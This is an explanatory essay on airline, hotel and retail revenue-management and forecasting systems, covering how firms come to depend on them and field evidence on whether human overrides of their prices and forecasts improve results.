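# How organisations come to depend on automated decision systems, and whether human override works

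## What does a revenue-management or forecasting system do, and where can people override it?

Revenue management is the practice of selling a fixed, perishable capacity, such as the seats on a flight or a hotel's rooms on one night, to customers who will pay different prices. An airline earns nothing from a seat left empty at departure, but if it sells the seat cheaply in March, it can't sell it in May to a business traveller who would have paid three times as much. A *revenue management system* is software that forecasts demand for such a capacity and decides how much of it to sell at each price. Airlines built the first large systems, and hotels, car-rental firms and retailers took up the idea. Retailers and manufacturers also run forecasting systems, which predict sales and turn the predictions into orders for stock.

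Firms that run this software usually also employ people who may overrule it. An *override* occurs when a person replaces the system's output, or changes its inputs in order to change that output. *Revenue management systems as symbiotic analytics systems* (Schütze, Cleophas and Tarafdar, 2020) gives the most detailed account of how these employees and the software work together. It is a field study inside an airline with more than 6,000 departures a day, where one of the researchers worked as an analyst for three months and then in the IT department for over a year. Analysts there could overwrite the result of every automated step. The study covers a single firm and rests on only four formal interviews, but the same software is sold to other airlines, and its design suggests that the arrangement is common.

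### One flight through the loop

To forecast demand for a Tuesday morning flight six months away, an airline's system starts with records of earlier departures. These show how many people booked, how long before departure, and in which fare class (a price with its own conditions, such as "no refund"), as well as which classes were on sale at the time. Sales understate demand, because a customer who wanted the cheap class after it had closed either bought a more expensive ticket or didn't book. The system therefore first estimates how many people would have booked each class if it had stayed open, which airlines call *unconstraining*.

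The system uses these estimates to forecast demand for the Tuesday flight. The forecast covers how many customers to expect in each class as departure approaches, how they will choose between classes, and how many will cancel or not turn up. It combines a baseline with seasonal patterns and special events.

The forecast then goes to the *optimiser*, the part of the system that turns it into prices, stock orders or seat allocations. At the airline in the field study, the optimiser mainly produces a *bid price* for each flight, an estimate of what one more seat would earn if the airline kept it for a later customer. The optimiser also corrects each fare for the revenue the airline loses when people who would have paid more buy the cheaper class because it is open. The reservation inventory offers a class only where the corrected fare exceeds the bid price. As seats sell, the inventory records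 the bookings and the classes on offer, and the next forecast uses these records.

IATA's *Revenue Management* (2025), an explainer from the airlines' trade association, describes the same cycle from the staff's point of view. When a flight is six months from departure and has sold about a tenth of its seats, forecasters project its final revenue and compare it with that of past flights or with acceptable limits. Pricing and inventory staff then change what is on sale, and the results feed back into the forecast.

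Because of this loop, the system's data partly reflect its own earlier decisions. If the optimiser closes the cheap class early, the records contain no late sales in that class, and the next forecast has to rely on an estimate of what they would have been. Bookings made after an analyst's override also enter the records unless someone removes them.

Hotels use the same loop for rooms instead of seats, and many of their systems produce a nightly rate directly. A fashion chain commits to its quantities before the season and can then adjust mainly the price, so a markdown system forecasts how fast the remaining stock will sell at each discount. In a stock-forecasting system, the price usually stays fixed and the optimiser chooses how much to order. The resulting sales or stockouts feed the next forecast. Van Ryzin and Talluri (2005), in *An Introduction to Revenue Management*, point out that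 the basic airline problem closely resembles the "newsboy" problem of inventory theory, in which a vendor must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many people will want one. An airline must likewise decide how many seats to hold for late customers before knowing how many will come.

### Littlewood's rule

The simplest optimiser handles two fares on one flight. Ken Littlewood worked out its logic at the British airline BOAC, in *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (1972, reprinted in 2005). The paper also proposed that airlines should maximise a flight's revenue rather than its passenger numbers.

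Suppose that the fares are $300 and $100, and that the customers for the cheap fare book first. A request for a $100 ticket arrives when *x* seats remain. Accepting it brings in $100 for certain. Refusing it keeps the *x*th seat for the high fare, and that seat will sell only if at least *x* high-fare customers appear. Littlewood's rule is to keep the seat for as long as the chance of selling it at the high fare, multiplied by the high fare, exceeds the low fare:

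300 × P(high-fare demand ≥ *x*) > 100

The airline should therefore go on holding seats until the chance of selling the next one at $300 falls to one in three. The number it holds back for later customers who pay more is the *protection level*. If high-fare demand follows a normal distribution, van Ryzin and Talluri give the protection level as

mean + *z* × standard deviation,

where *z* is the point on the standard normal curve that has a share of 1 − (low fare ÷ high fare) of the distribution below it. Here that share is two thirds, so *z* is about 0.43. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, the rule protects 50 + 0.43 × 15, or about 56 seats. On an aircraft with 150 seats, the airline would sell at most 94 at the discount.

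The protection level is above the mean because the high fare is so much higher than the low one. When the two prices are closer together, it drops below the mean. Teaching slides from Seoul National University give the example of a Philadelphia hotel with 118 rooms, a discount rate of $159 and a regular rate of $225. Demand at the regular rate is assumed to follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 27.3 rooms. The rule protects 24 rooms, fewer than the hotel expects to fill at $225, because turning away a guest who would pay $159 risks losing that money for the chance of an extra $66.

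Suppose an analyst at the airline thinks the forecast is too low, perhaps because of a trade fair, and raises the mean by 15%, from 50 to 57.5. The fares and the standard deviation stay the same. The optimiser repeats the calculation and protects about 64 seats, so the number of discount seats falls from 94 to 86, even though the analyst didn't directly change any fares or seat allocations. This is a *forecast adjustment*, an override made by changing the system's demand forecast. It can look like a mere correction of the data while working as a decision about what to sell.

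| Seats remaining | Expected high-fare revenue from holding the last of them, original forecast (mean 50) | The same after the 15% adjustment (mean 57.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $224 | $264 |
| 50 | $150 | $207 |
| 56 | $103 | $162 |
| 57 | $96 | $154 |
| 64 | $53 | $100 |
| 70 | $27 | $61 |

Each dollar figure is the bid price at that point, and the airline accepts a $100 booking only when the bid price is $100 or less. The table also shows that if the analyst is right, and there are enough discount customers to fill the plane, the eight extra protected seats earn about $210 more per flight on average than they would have at $100 each. If the original forecast was right, they earn about $210 less. The optimiser cannot tell which case is true, because it takes the mean as given.

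Littlewood's rule assumes that customers buying cheap tickets all book before those buying expensive ones, which is not true in real markets. It also assumes that demand for the high fare is unaffected by whether the low fare is open. Van Ryzin and Talluri call this a weakness, since some travellers who would pay $300 will take the $100 ticket if they see it. The rule also handles only two fares, while airlines sell at many. A popular shortcut for many fares, one of a family of methods called *expected marginal seat revenue*, treats all the higher fare classes as a single class, priced at their average fare weighted by expected demand. It then applies Littlewood's rule to that combined class and the next class down. Van Ryzin and Talluri cite studies in which this shortcut came within 0.5% of the best possible revenue, though a comparison on Lufthansa data gave more mixed results. How well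 the shortcut works depends on the figures put into it, which separate departments supply at the large US airline studied in Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues' *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (2024).

### Where a person can step in

An analyst can protect 64 seats without changing the forecast, either by multiplying the original bid price by 1.9 or by entering a limit of 86 in the inventory. Both would close the $100 fare at the same point as changing the forecast would. The three methods differ in how far the change spreads and who can undo it.

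People can first intervene during data cleaning. Analysts at the airline that Schütze and colleagues observed mark sales records that should not be used in later forecasts, such as those from a strike or bad weather. This has no immediate effect, but it changes every forecast that would have used those records.

The airline's analysts can then adjust the forecast. They can raise it for the summer months, mark a trade fair or a school holiday, or shift the whole baseline when a competitor enters the market. For a new route with no sales history, they pick a similar route, and the system uses that route's data until the new one has enough of its own. The forecasters interviewed said all this was difficult. They could not easily tell whether a forecast was wrong or how the rest of the system would react to a change. They also could not measure the effect afterwards, because nobody sees the bookings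 that would have come in without the adjustment.

Parameters are the settings that govern the optimiser. An analyst can scale a bid price up or down, or set a minimum or maximum for it. Overbooking has separate limits, which balance the cost of turning a passenger away against the revenue lost on an empty seat. In hotel software, the most important parameters may be the lowest and highest rates for each room type. Prostay's manual, *Automated pricing with Autopilot*, tells users to enter both before switching the automation on, because no other setting constrains it as tightly.

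People can also change the final price or offer. The airline's analysts block a class, confirm passengers from the waiting list, or cap sales on a flight, regardless of the optimiser's recommendation. They can also bring back a class that the system would never offer. An override at this stage takes precedence over all earlier ones, which affects who holds power in the firm. Under the airline's old system, one department made the forecasts and another managed the optimiser and the inventory, so the second could easily undo what the first had done. The airline then replaced the software and reorganised the work so that both groups had access to the forecasts and the optimiser. The analysts responsible for individual flights still made the final decisions, and the total number of analysts did not change.

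In batch approval, a manager looks over a set of outputs, such as a list of new prices, and accepts them all at once. This takes far less time than setting each price by hand, and the manager can give each one less thought.

As a last resort, people can switch off all or part of the system. A hotel can stop its software from publishing rates and go back to entering them itself. Some airline products let users switch off only part of the automation. The one that the Indian carrier IndiGo has chosen can set prices by fixed rules, scientific models or a mixture of the two, according to IATA. Very small transport companies can control their sales by hand, but Schütze and colleagues consider a fully manual process inconceivable at the scale of the airline they studied. For such a firm, switching everything off is mostly a theoretical option unless it has a simpler automatic method to fall back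 on.

### What happens when nobody acts

The same staff right to override can produce very different results at two firms, depending on what the software does when nobody makes a decision. In a *recommendation system*, the output takes effect only if a person accepts it, whereas under *default execution* it takes effect unless a person stops it.

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studies hotels where an outside company's algorithm recommended room prices. The old price stayed in place until a manager accepted the recommendation or entered a different price. Accepting a set of recommendations took one click, while entering a different price meant going through several screens. For a given room type and arrival date, managers changed the price about once a month, but the recommendations changed four times as often, so hotels often kept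 an old price after the algorithm had recommended a new one.

Under default execution, the same busy manager leaves the hotel with a new price that nobody has examined. Cloudbeds' *How to use the AI Autopilot feature*, another hotel-software manual, describes an engine that publishes its prices directly, as often as hourly. A revenue manager would otherwise review and accept each one. The hotel group Marriott was making a similar change a decade ago. Its *Q4 2016 Revenue Management Update* (2016) announced a function that let its price optimiser publish rates automatically, which the group was extending to all Marriott-branded hotels. The airline inventory control described above also runs by default. Seats go on and off sale all day, and analysts intervene in a small part of the traffic.

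Many products mix the two arrangements. Garcia and colleagues note that some pricing companies let the algorithm carry out any change within an agreed range and require human approval only outside it. Prostay's users choose which pricing strategies can change a rate automatically and which need approval first. A single setting can therefore switch a product from one arrangement to the other, and suppliers may have an interest in which one their clients use. The US Justice Department's complaint against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents to landlords, alleges that the company made recommendations easy to accept and more time-consuming to decline, and that it pushed clients to adopt "auto-accept" settings (Federal Register, 2025).

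The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. Garcia and colleagues use this distinction to argue that when a hotel manager copies an algorithm's recommended price because checking it would take too long, real authority passes to the algorithm, even though the manager keeps the formal authority to set any price.

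## How does a firm come to depend on such a system?

Until the early 1970s, nearly all quantitative research on airline reservations dealt with overbooking, the practice of selling more tickets than seats because some passengers never turn up. McGill and van Ryzin (1999), in *Revenue Management: Research Overview and Prospects*, trace the change to discount tickets such as BOAC's "earlybird" fares, for passengers who booked at least 21 days ahead. These fares could fill seats that would otherwise have stayed empty, but the airline now had to decide how many seats to hold back for full-fare customers. It couldn't use a fixed percentage because booking patterns varied with the route, the season, the day of the week and the gap between the fares. Littlewood's rule could give a separate answer for each flight. To sell discounts without losing full-fare revenue, an airline therefore needed detailed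 booking histories and a computer system to apply the limits.

American Airlines began research on its reservations in the early 1960s. It launched its Super Saver discounts in April 1977, the year before Congress deregulated US air fares. Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow (1992) explain in *Yield Management at American Airlines* that managing reservations was too large a problem to solve at once, so American's analysts split it into three parts. One set of models calculated how far to overbook, and another how many seats to sell at a discount. A third handled "traffic management", the choice between passengers on different journeys who want seats on the same flight. The work won a prize in 1991. According to INFORMS's prize citation, *American Airlines*, the company put the benefit at $1.4 billion over three years and expected more than $500 million a year after that. These are American's own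 estimates, and nobody could observe what it would have earned without the models.

### Competing without a system

In January 1985 American Airlines introduced new discounts, the Ultimate Super Savers, to compete with the low-cost carrier People Express. Donald Burr, who ran People Express, said that it had been profitable until then and "tipped right over into losing $50 million a month", in a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare uses in its teaching material.

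The flight in the earlier example has 150 seats and fares of $300 and $100. An airline that sells only $300 tickets expects about 50 customers and $15,000. If it sells $100 tickets without limit, and early customers fill the plane, it also takes $15,000. If it protects 56 seats for customers paying $300 and sells the other 94 at $100, it expects a little over $23,000. It could then halve the discount fare to $50 and still expect more than $18,000. A rival that charges everyone $100 would have to match the $50 fare or lose its customers, and if it matched the fare, it would take only $7,500 from a full plane.

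This arithmetic overstates the advantage because it assumes that no business traveller switches to the cheap ticket. Burr also had an obvious interest in blaming a competitor's fares. But the example shows why an airline without such a system was in danger even if its costs were low. A competitor with one could cut prices on the seats it expected to have left over and keep charging full fare for the rest.

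By 1999, McGill and van Ryzin report, most of the world's major airlines and many smaller ones had some form of revenue management. Researchers had also written about its use in hotels, car rental, cruise lines, railways and broadcasting. Hotels could get the technique from outside firms early on. Hospitality Net's *The Origin Of Revenue Management In The Hospitality Industry* describes a September 1988 New York Times report on a hotel system that an accounting firm had developed with a New Hampshire company. The car-rental firm National adopted a programme to manage its fleet, prices and reservations after its owner, General Motors, took a $744 million charge on the business in 1993. Retailers later applied similar methods to promotions and online prices. Many of these firms did not have to work out the mathematics themselves, which made the systems easier to adopt and left the expertise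 with the supplier.

### More decisions than people can make

Once a firm has an automated system, it tends to take on more decisions than its staff could handle. McGill and van Ryzin cite a 1995 report that a large reservations system had to process 5,000 transactions a second at peak times. The software had only milliseconds to accept or refuse a request, so it checked each one against limits it had calculated in advance instead of working out the request's full value. Analysts could change the limits but had no part in individual decisions.

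Airlines often open bookings 300 days or more ahead. The airline that Schütze and colleagues observed had 6,000 departures a day, so a 300-day window would mean about 1.8 million future flights on sale at once. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need 30,000 hours, or more than 16 years of full-time work, to look at them all once.

Prices have multiplied as well. US domestic airlines made a reported 30,000 price changes a day in 1989. Around 2017, ATPCO, the company through which airlines publish their fares, had 170 million fares in its database and was processing 3.9 million fare changes a day, up from 1.5 million less than ten years earlier. The 1989 figure covers a much smaller market, so it can't be compared with ATPCO's to calculate a growth rate. Much of this activity is possible only because airlines have automated it, and an airline that reprices by hand would struggle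 to keep pace with automated rivals. An airline returning to manual control would first have to give up most of its fares.

The systems also changed what airlines tried to control. Early ones managed each flight separately, while later ones compared whole journeys, including connections. A booking from Hamburg to Chicago through Frankfurt can displace one passenger on the first flight and a different one on the second, and each might also have had a connection. Analysts could perhaps manage seats on a few separate flights with a spreadsheet, but they could not trace these effects through a network.

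### Jobs that follow the software

A firm can come to divide its jobs the way its system divides the work. The airline in the field study had two departments that matched the two stages of its old software, which first predicted every aspect of demand and then optimised the offer. Analysts in the second department couldn't see the detailed forecasts, so when the seats on offer looked wrong they had to alert the forecasters, who did not always understand the optimiser's settings. Staff told the researchers that this took a lot of time and effort.

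The new software makes separate predictions of how many people want to travel and how much they are willing to pay, and the airline divided its analysts' jobs in the same way. "Market" analysts handle fares and customers' choices between fare classes for whole journeys. "Leg" analysts handle the level of demand, the bid price and the classes on sale for individual flights. Because one flight carries passengers on many journeys, a Leg analyst may have to consult several Market analysts about a single problem. Some Leg analysts objected that they would be responsible for a flight's revenue without controlling one of the main settings that affect it.

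Most of the analysts looked forward to the change, but they were interviewed before starting the new jobs, so the interviews can't show whether the new arrangement worked better. Under both the old and new structures, no analyst does the whole task, and an analyst's expertise is largely knowing how to correct one part of a particular kind of system. To replace the software, the airline therefore also had to rewrite job descriptions, retrain people and move the boundary between departments.

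Specialists at the airline expected that better algorithms would eventually mean fewer adjustments by analysts. Schütze and colleagues doubt this, although they had no figures to test it. They think the airline employs analysts because it assumes the software has flaws, and that the analysts have become very good at pointing them out. The researchers also know of no published method, even a theoretical one, that adjusts automatically for everything that affects demand. Another explanation is that people whose job is to correct a system will probably keep finding things to correct, whether or not the corrections raise revenue.

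Performance targets may also make a department more dependent on its system. The airline's analysts compare each flight's bookings and yield (roughly the average revenue per passenger) with the previous year's. The same kind of system helped produce those earlier figures, so a good result means only that the flight did better than it had under similar management.

Such measures can also favour the wrong method. If the extra demand never comes, the analyst's decision to protect 64 seats on the example flight loses about $210. It also raises the average fare from about $166 to about $172, with six fewer passengers on board, so the mistake would make an analyst with a yield target look better. By the same measure, a new pricing method that earned more by selling more cheap seats would look like a failure. Schütze and colleagues describe the airline's benchmarks but don't test their effects,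 so this argument rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

### Standards that a firm can't change alone

Airlines share many of the systems they sell through. They file fares with ATPCO, and travel agents find and book flights through global distribution systems, networks that show many airlines' offers in one place. Each fare belongs to a booking class with a one-letter code, which limits an airline to 26 price points in any market. If two adjacent classes are priced at $200 and $260, the airline can't offer $230, even if its optimiser calculates that $230 would earn the most.

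In its guide to *continuous pricing*, a newer method in which an airline can choose any price, Lufthansa blames outdated technology in the distribution systems for this restriction and for the unnecessary jumps between prices. Lufthansa isn't neutral, because it wants more control over how its tickets reach customers, but ATPCO (2019) gives the same limit of 26. IATA cites an estimate by Nicholas Liotta, a researcher at MIT, that continuous pricing would raise revenue by 1–2%. For an airline with annual revenue of $10 billion, that would be $100–200 million a year.

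Fürstenau, Cleophas and Kliewer (2020), in *How Do Market Standards Inhibit the Enactment of Digital Capabilities?*, studied a European airline that had difficulty introducing a new approach to pricing. They found that the difficulty came from existing standards entrenched in the industry's pricing and distribution systems. The airline concentrated on local improvements and technical workarounds instead of the larger change.

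Several of the ways ATPCO lists to get past the 26-price limit would leave most of the old structure in place. For example, an airline could use automation to file a separate set of fares for each departure day, or run an engine that adds a discount or surcharge to a fare it has already filed. These options bring some of the benefit sooner, but they also give the airline more software that relies on filed fares. Standards have made it slower and harder for an airline to move to continuous pricing by itself, though IATA reports that some large carriers have introduced it.

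### Forgetting how to do the work

The clearest account of skill loss, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), examines a northern European firm with nearly 1,000 employees that keeps other companies' books. Part of its work is fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, machines and vehicles lose value. In the firm's country, the loss of value a company records in its accounts can differ from the amount it reports for tax. Accountants have to track this difference for each client because it builds up over the years and becomes very hard to trace if neglected.

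In 2008 the firm bought specialised software for this work. Accountants entered the purchase prices and chose a method of depreciation, and the software calculated the figures and produced a report in the tax office's own format. The supplier updated it whenever the law changed. By all accounts it worked extremely well. Errors fell, the tax office had fewer questions, and the accountants had more time for other work.

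The accountants also neglected three tasks that had maintained their knowledge. They no longer followed the steps of the calculation, although the software had a function that explained them. They paid less attention to changes in tax law because the software already incorporated them, and one accountant recalled not listening during internal training. They also stopped checking the results. When the tax office asked a question, another accountant copied the answer the software suggested, even though she and her colleagues remained legally responsible for the reports. The firm had made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge up to date, but it never tested the others or required them to take outside courses.

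In 2015 managers dropped the software because they wanted a single system for the whole firm. The replacement had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to Excel. The employee who knew the old software best left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax office began to ask why balance sheets did not match. The old software had automatically allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax figures. Nobody had done this since the change, and some accountants hadn't known the step existed. When the director asked one of them where certain numbers came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

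The firm had to call in consultants from the old supplier to trace the errors. Its accountants then studied old client records to work out how the software had reached its figures, wrote manuals, and attended courses that were now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline as a loop. Relying on the software makes people less attentive, so they forget how the work is done or never learn it. The task then becomes harder to do by hand, which gives them another reason to rely on the software. A similar loop affects managers. As long as results are good, they have no business case for paying for skills that nobody seems to need. Meanwhile, the supplier gains bargaining power, because it may be the only party that still understands the work.

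The study covers one firm and relies on 25 interviews, most of them with its staff, who had to recall events going back several years. The researchers did not test anyone's skills before or after. Forgetting also only partly explains the lack of skill, since two of the accountants had joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never learned the difficult cases as thoroughly as an older colleague. Any firm that plans to fall back on experienced staff will eventually lose them, even if none of them forgets anything. Airline analysts may keep more of their skill because they intervene every day, but they practise adjusting forecasts rather than producing them.

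### Why changing one part gains little

The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts developed a theory of *complementarity* that helps explain why these ties are hard to undo. Two practices are complementary when adopting one raises the gain from adopting the other. A firm that has fitted its software, jobs, targets and sales channels to each other may therefore lose money by improving just one of them, even if changing them all would be profitable.

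Suppose an airline with revenue of $10 billion is considering continuous pricing. The pricing software costs $50 million a year and the distribution technology $40 million. If the airline installs both, it gains $150 million in revenue. If it installs the software alone, it gains only $20 million, because it still has to round each price to one of its 26 classes. The distribution technology alone adds no revenue. The $150 million is the midpoint of the 1–2% estimate, and the other figures are invented.

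| Change in yearly profit | Old distribution | New distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Old pricing software | $0 | −$40 million |
| New pricing software | −$30 million | +$60 million |

A manager who tries the new software first will see a loss of $30 million and may well conclude that the idea doesn't work. With the new distribution technology in place, the same software would improve the result by $100 million. The airline can only reach the better position by making both changes, and it needs travel agents and other companies to make some of the changes too.

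The airline that Schütze and colleagues studied changed its software and its analysts' jobs together. It left alone the part that connects most directly to industry standards, and analysts still set and filed fares largely by hand. This fits the theory but does not confirm it, because the researchers could not observe how the new software would have performed with the old jobs.

### When dependence is a good bargain

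Depending on a system isn't necessarily a mistake. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more, just as most drivers of automatic cars don't miss changing gear. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could use to learn something useful. A firm that refuses to automate also gives up the savings and may fall behind its competitors. After its bad experience, the accounting firm tried to add similar automated functions to its new system while making sure that its accountants understood the work.

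Whether a firm should maintain a manual alternative depends partly on cost. If training and practice cost €50,000 a year, and the firm has a one in twenty chance each year of having to work without the software, keeping the skill saves money only if lacking it then would cost more than €1 million. This calculation hardly applies to a large airline, because full manual control isn't a realistic alternative.

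However, the sum leaves out the software errors that staff can notice when they are able to do the work themselves. Such errors might be far more common than complete breakdowns. The benefit of noticing them is largest where staff remain answerable for the result, as the accountants did. A firm also has to know what its software does before it can estimate the cost of losing it. The accounting firm's managers chose when to withdraw the software, and they could have retrained their staff beforehand if they had realised how much the accountants relied on it.

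## Do the people who override improve the result?

Firms pay people to correct their systems, and those people usually believe their corrections help. This belief is hard to check, because nobody sees what the same flight or product would have earned without the correction.

### Why a firm's own records mislead

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, lets an algorithm set its prices and lets managers override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* that overrides made up about 7% of daily prices there and accounted for about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. On average, an overridden price brought in more than twice as much revenue as an untouched one, but each euro of that revenue yielded less than half as much profit. These differences don't show whether overriding helped or hurt, because the managers chose which products to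 override.

Comparing overridden decisions with untouched ones can mislead, because people choose which decisions to override. Suppose an airline's analysts step in on 100 flights that look weak. Those flights earn $20,000 each, while the flights they leave alone earn $23,000, so an override seems to cost $3,000. But if the weak flights would have earned only $19,000 without help, each override gained $1,000. The comparison can also make overrides look better than they are, as when analysts step in during a trade fair on flights that would have done well anyway.

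Comparing the same flight before and after an override doesn't reliably show whether the override helped. People tend to intervene when recent sales look strange, and some of that strangeness is chance. Sales would often have moved back towards normal anyway, but the override gets the credit. Statisticians also can't fully correct for the differences between flights with overrides and flights without them. They can adjust only for what the data contain, and the best reason for an override is that the person knows something the data don't include.

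A better method is to let people propose overrides as usual and then block some at random. Every item in the comparison is then one that somebody wanted to override, and only chance decides which overrides take effect. If the blocked and unblocked groups are large enough, any clear difference in profit between them must come from the overrides.

### Car parts that the merchants wanted to keep

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's tool forecast the sales of each part in each store and recommended removing parts that were not worth their shelf space. Its buyers, known as merchants, could accept or reject each removal. The tool used local car registrations, weather conditions and each product's history, according to *In an Algorithmic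 Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an account from Kushwaha's university, George Mason University. The merchants still rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations.

Every override in this trial kept a part that the tool would have dropped. For each part, the retailer followed the tool in about 15% of stores, picked at random, and followed the merchants in the rest. The trial covered more than 30,000 parts over 12 months, though the main analysis uses the 4,397 that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores. Since the same parts appear in both groups of stores, the merchants' choice of parts can't explain a difference in profit.

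The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on the flagged parts in the experiment, not across the retailer's whole business. The loss came entirely from parts whose sales had levelled off or were falling. On growth-stage parts, which were new to the market, the merchants did better than the tool, by more than 23% according to George Mason University. The average was negative because most of the parts were older.

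The difference between new and old parts is also better supported than the average loss, which is only marginally significant in several of the paper's checks. If overrides made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large between 5% and 10% of the time. The difference between new and old parts is much clearer in the same checks.

Kesavan and Kushwaha think the merchants did well on new parts because they had information from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually has it repaired at a dealership, which buys parts from the original manufacturer. An outside retailer therefore has almost no sales history for those parts, but the manufacturer knows how many it is selling. In interviews, merchants said they talked to suppliers about this all the time.

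The experiment did not test that explanation separately. Perhaps the tool dropped products without a history too readily. If so, a fixed rule to keep all new parts might have earned as much as the merchants did, without any conversations with suppliers. To distinguish the two explanations, the retailer would have to compare the new parts merchants chose to keep with new parts it kept automatically.

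### Two experiments at Zalando

The experiments at Zalando tested overrides of an algorithm whose prices take effect unless somebody changes them. Each week the system forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discounts. An optimiser then picks a discount between 0% and 70%, within limits that prevent sudden or extreme changes. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can propose a different discount. Their overrides can only lower a price, and they apply the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can vary it by country. Pricing managers approve the proposals in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discount suits the country but don't examine individual prices.

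Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, and the firm was reluctant to risk much money on the first test. The researchers therefore ranked the managers' overrides in advance. For each one, Zalando's software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, and the researchers used the difference to measure the override's quality. The first experiment included only the lower-ranked half of the overrides and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries over 15 days.

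The researchers randomised groups of similar products instead of individual products. If they had blocked the discount on one pair of boots and allowed it on a similar pair, some customers would have switched to the cheaper boots, and the comparison would have exaggerated the effect. The category managers did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to change the prices they proposed.

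Blocking the overrides raised prices by about 36%, or 30% in the paper's own approximation. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, while profit rose by 237%. The profit increase is relative to the estimated profit on the same items over the same days if the overrides had taken effect, not to Zalando's total profit.

The base may also have been small or negative. Huelden and colleagues divide the change in profit by the size of the base, ignoring its sign. A rise of 237% therefore means that blocking the overrides earned €337,000 if they would have earned €100,000 on these items, but €137,000 if they would have lost €100,000. When the researchers split the sample in two by predicted quality, the estimated base was positive for one half and negative for the other, which means the managers' prices were losing money on that second half.

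Fifteen days is also only part of a fashion season. Category managers often cut prices because they expect to have too much stock, and blocking those cuts left far more stock unsold. Zalando may have lost some of the extra profit later in the season if it then had to offer deeper discounts.

The second experiment blocked every override, whatever its predicted quality. It covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. Managers proposed and approved overrides for about 7% of the product and country combinations. The table shows what happened to those combinations when the researchers blocked the overrides. The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors, and a result whose range includes zero could be due to chance.

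| Overrides blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit | 95% range for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −38% | −12.7% | −29% to +4% |
| Better half by predicted quality | −51% | −32.1% | −54% to −11% |
| Worse half by predicted quality | −21% | +10.5% | −9% to +30% |

Taken together, the overrides had no statistically significant effect on profit, but they may still have had one, since the range runs from a substantial contribution to a small loss. The result for the better half of the overrides is clearer. Without them, Zalando would have made about a third less profit on the items concerned.

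The worse half in this experiment consists of the same kind of override that the first experiment blocked, but the gain from blocking them was about 10% instead of 237%, and it may have been due to chance. Huelden and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the smaller sample, which makes the estimate less certain but doesn't explain why it is so much lower. The difference may be partly because managers had made deeper price cuts in the first experiment, since blocking their overrides raised prices by 36% there and by only about 15% in the second. A base close to zero would also have inflated the first percentage. Both experiments suggest that the predictions can separate better overrides from worse ones, but the 237% is a poor guide to what another firm would gain by blocking the worst.

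Zalando's total results changed much less. Across the whole assortment, revenue and profit each fell by just under 4%, and neither change was statistically significant. Overall prices fell very slightly, although blocking discounts had raised them on the affected items. The researchers believe that the optimiser lowered other prices to keep the general price level on target. When a firm blocks an override, the system may therefore offset part of the effect by changing other prices.

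The value of these overrides also depends on what the firm wants. Zalando's algorithm maximises profit subject to a revenue target, and blocking the managers' discounts cut revenue on the affected items by 38%. The discounts had no measurable cost in profit, so a firm trying to grow could reasonably keep them, though a firm that cared only about profit would have less reason to.

### Adjusting forecasts

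If the software has kept its original forecast, researchers can test people's adjustments without blocking any of them. Once the sales are known, they check whether the original or the adjusted forecast was closer. Both forecasts are for the same product in the same month, so the comparison is fair even though people chose difficult cases to adjust.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) had already described the companies, all based in Britain: a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products, a subsidiary of an American pharmaceutical firm and a national retailer. On average the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts, and the food manufacturer adjusted 91%. The retailer adjusted only about 8%, but its four forecasters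 handled more than 26,000 forecasts a week, so each still made some 500 adjustments a week.

The usual measure of accuracy is the average percentage error, the gap between forecast and actual sales as a share of actual sales. In an example from Fildes and Goodwin, the system forecasts 600 units, the forecaster raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. The adjustment increases the error from about 3% to 12%. At the three manufacturers, though, adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points.

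Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more than smaller ones, which often made it worse. Fildes and Goodwin argue that a large change takes nerve, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so forecasters make one only when they have good information, such as news of a coming promotion. They make small changes for weaker reasons, including wanting to show that they are doing their job. Each small change did little damage, but making them took time. The pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of its managers' time.

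Downward adjustments helped much more than upward ones. At the manufacturers, more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, like the change from 600 to 650. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing tend to encourage. They found no evidence that forecasters had simply expected promotions to work sooner than they did. They estimate that the average error would have fallen by more than 20 points, instead of 3.6, if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones.

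The choice of measure accounts for some of that difference. If a company sells 100 units, the lowest possible forecast, zero, has an error of 100%, while a forecast of 400 has an error of 300%. Average percentage error therefore penalises high forecasts more, which makes upward adjustments look worse than they may be for the business, since running out of a medicine can cost more than storing a few extra boxes. The choice of measure doesn't affect the count of adjustments that went in the wrong direction.

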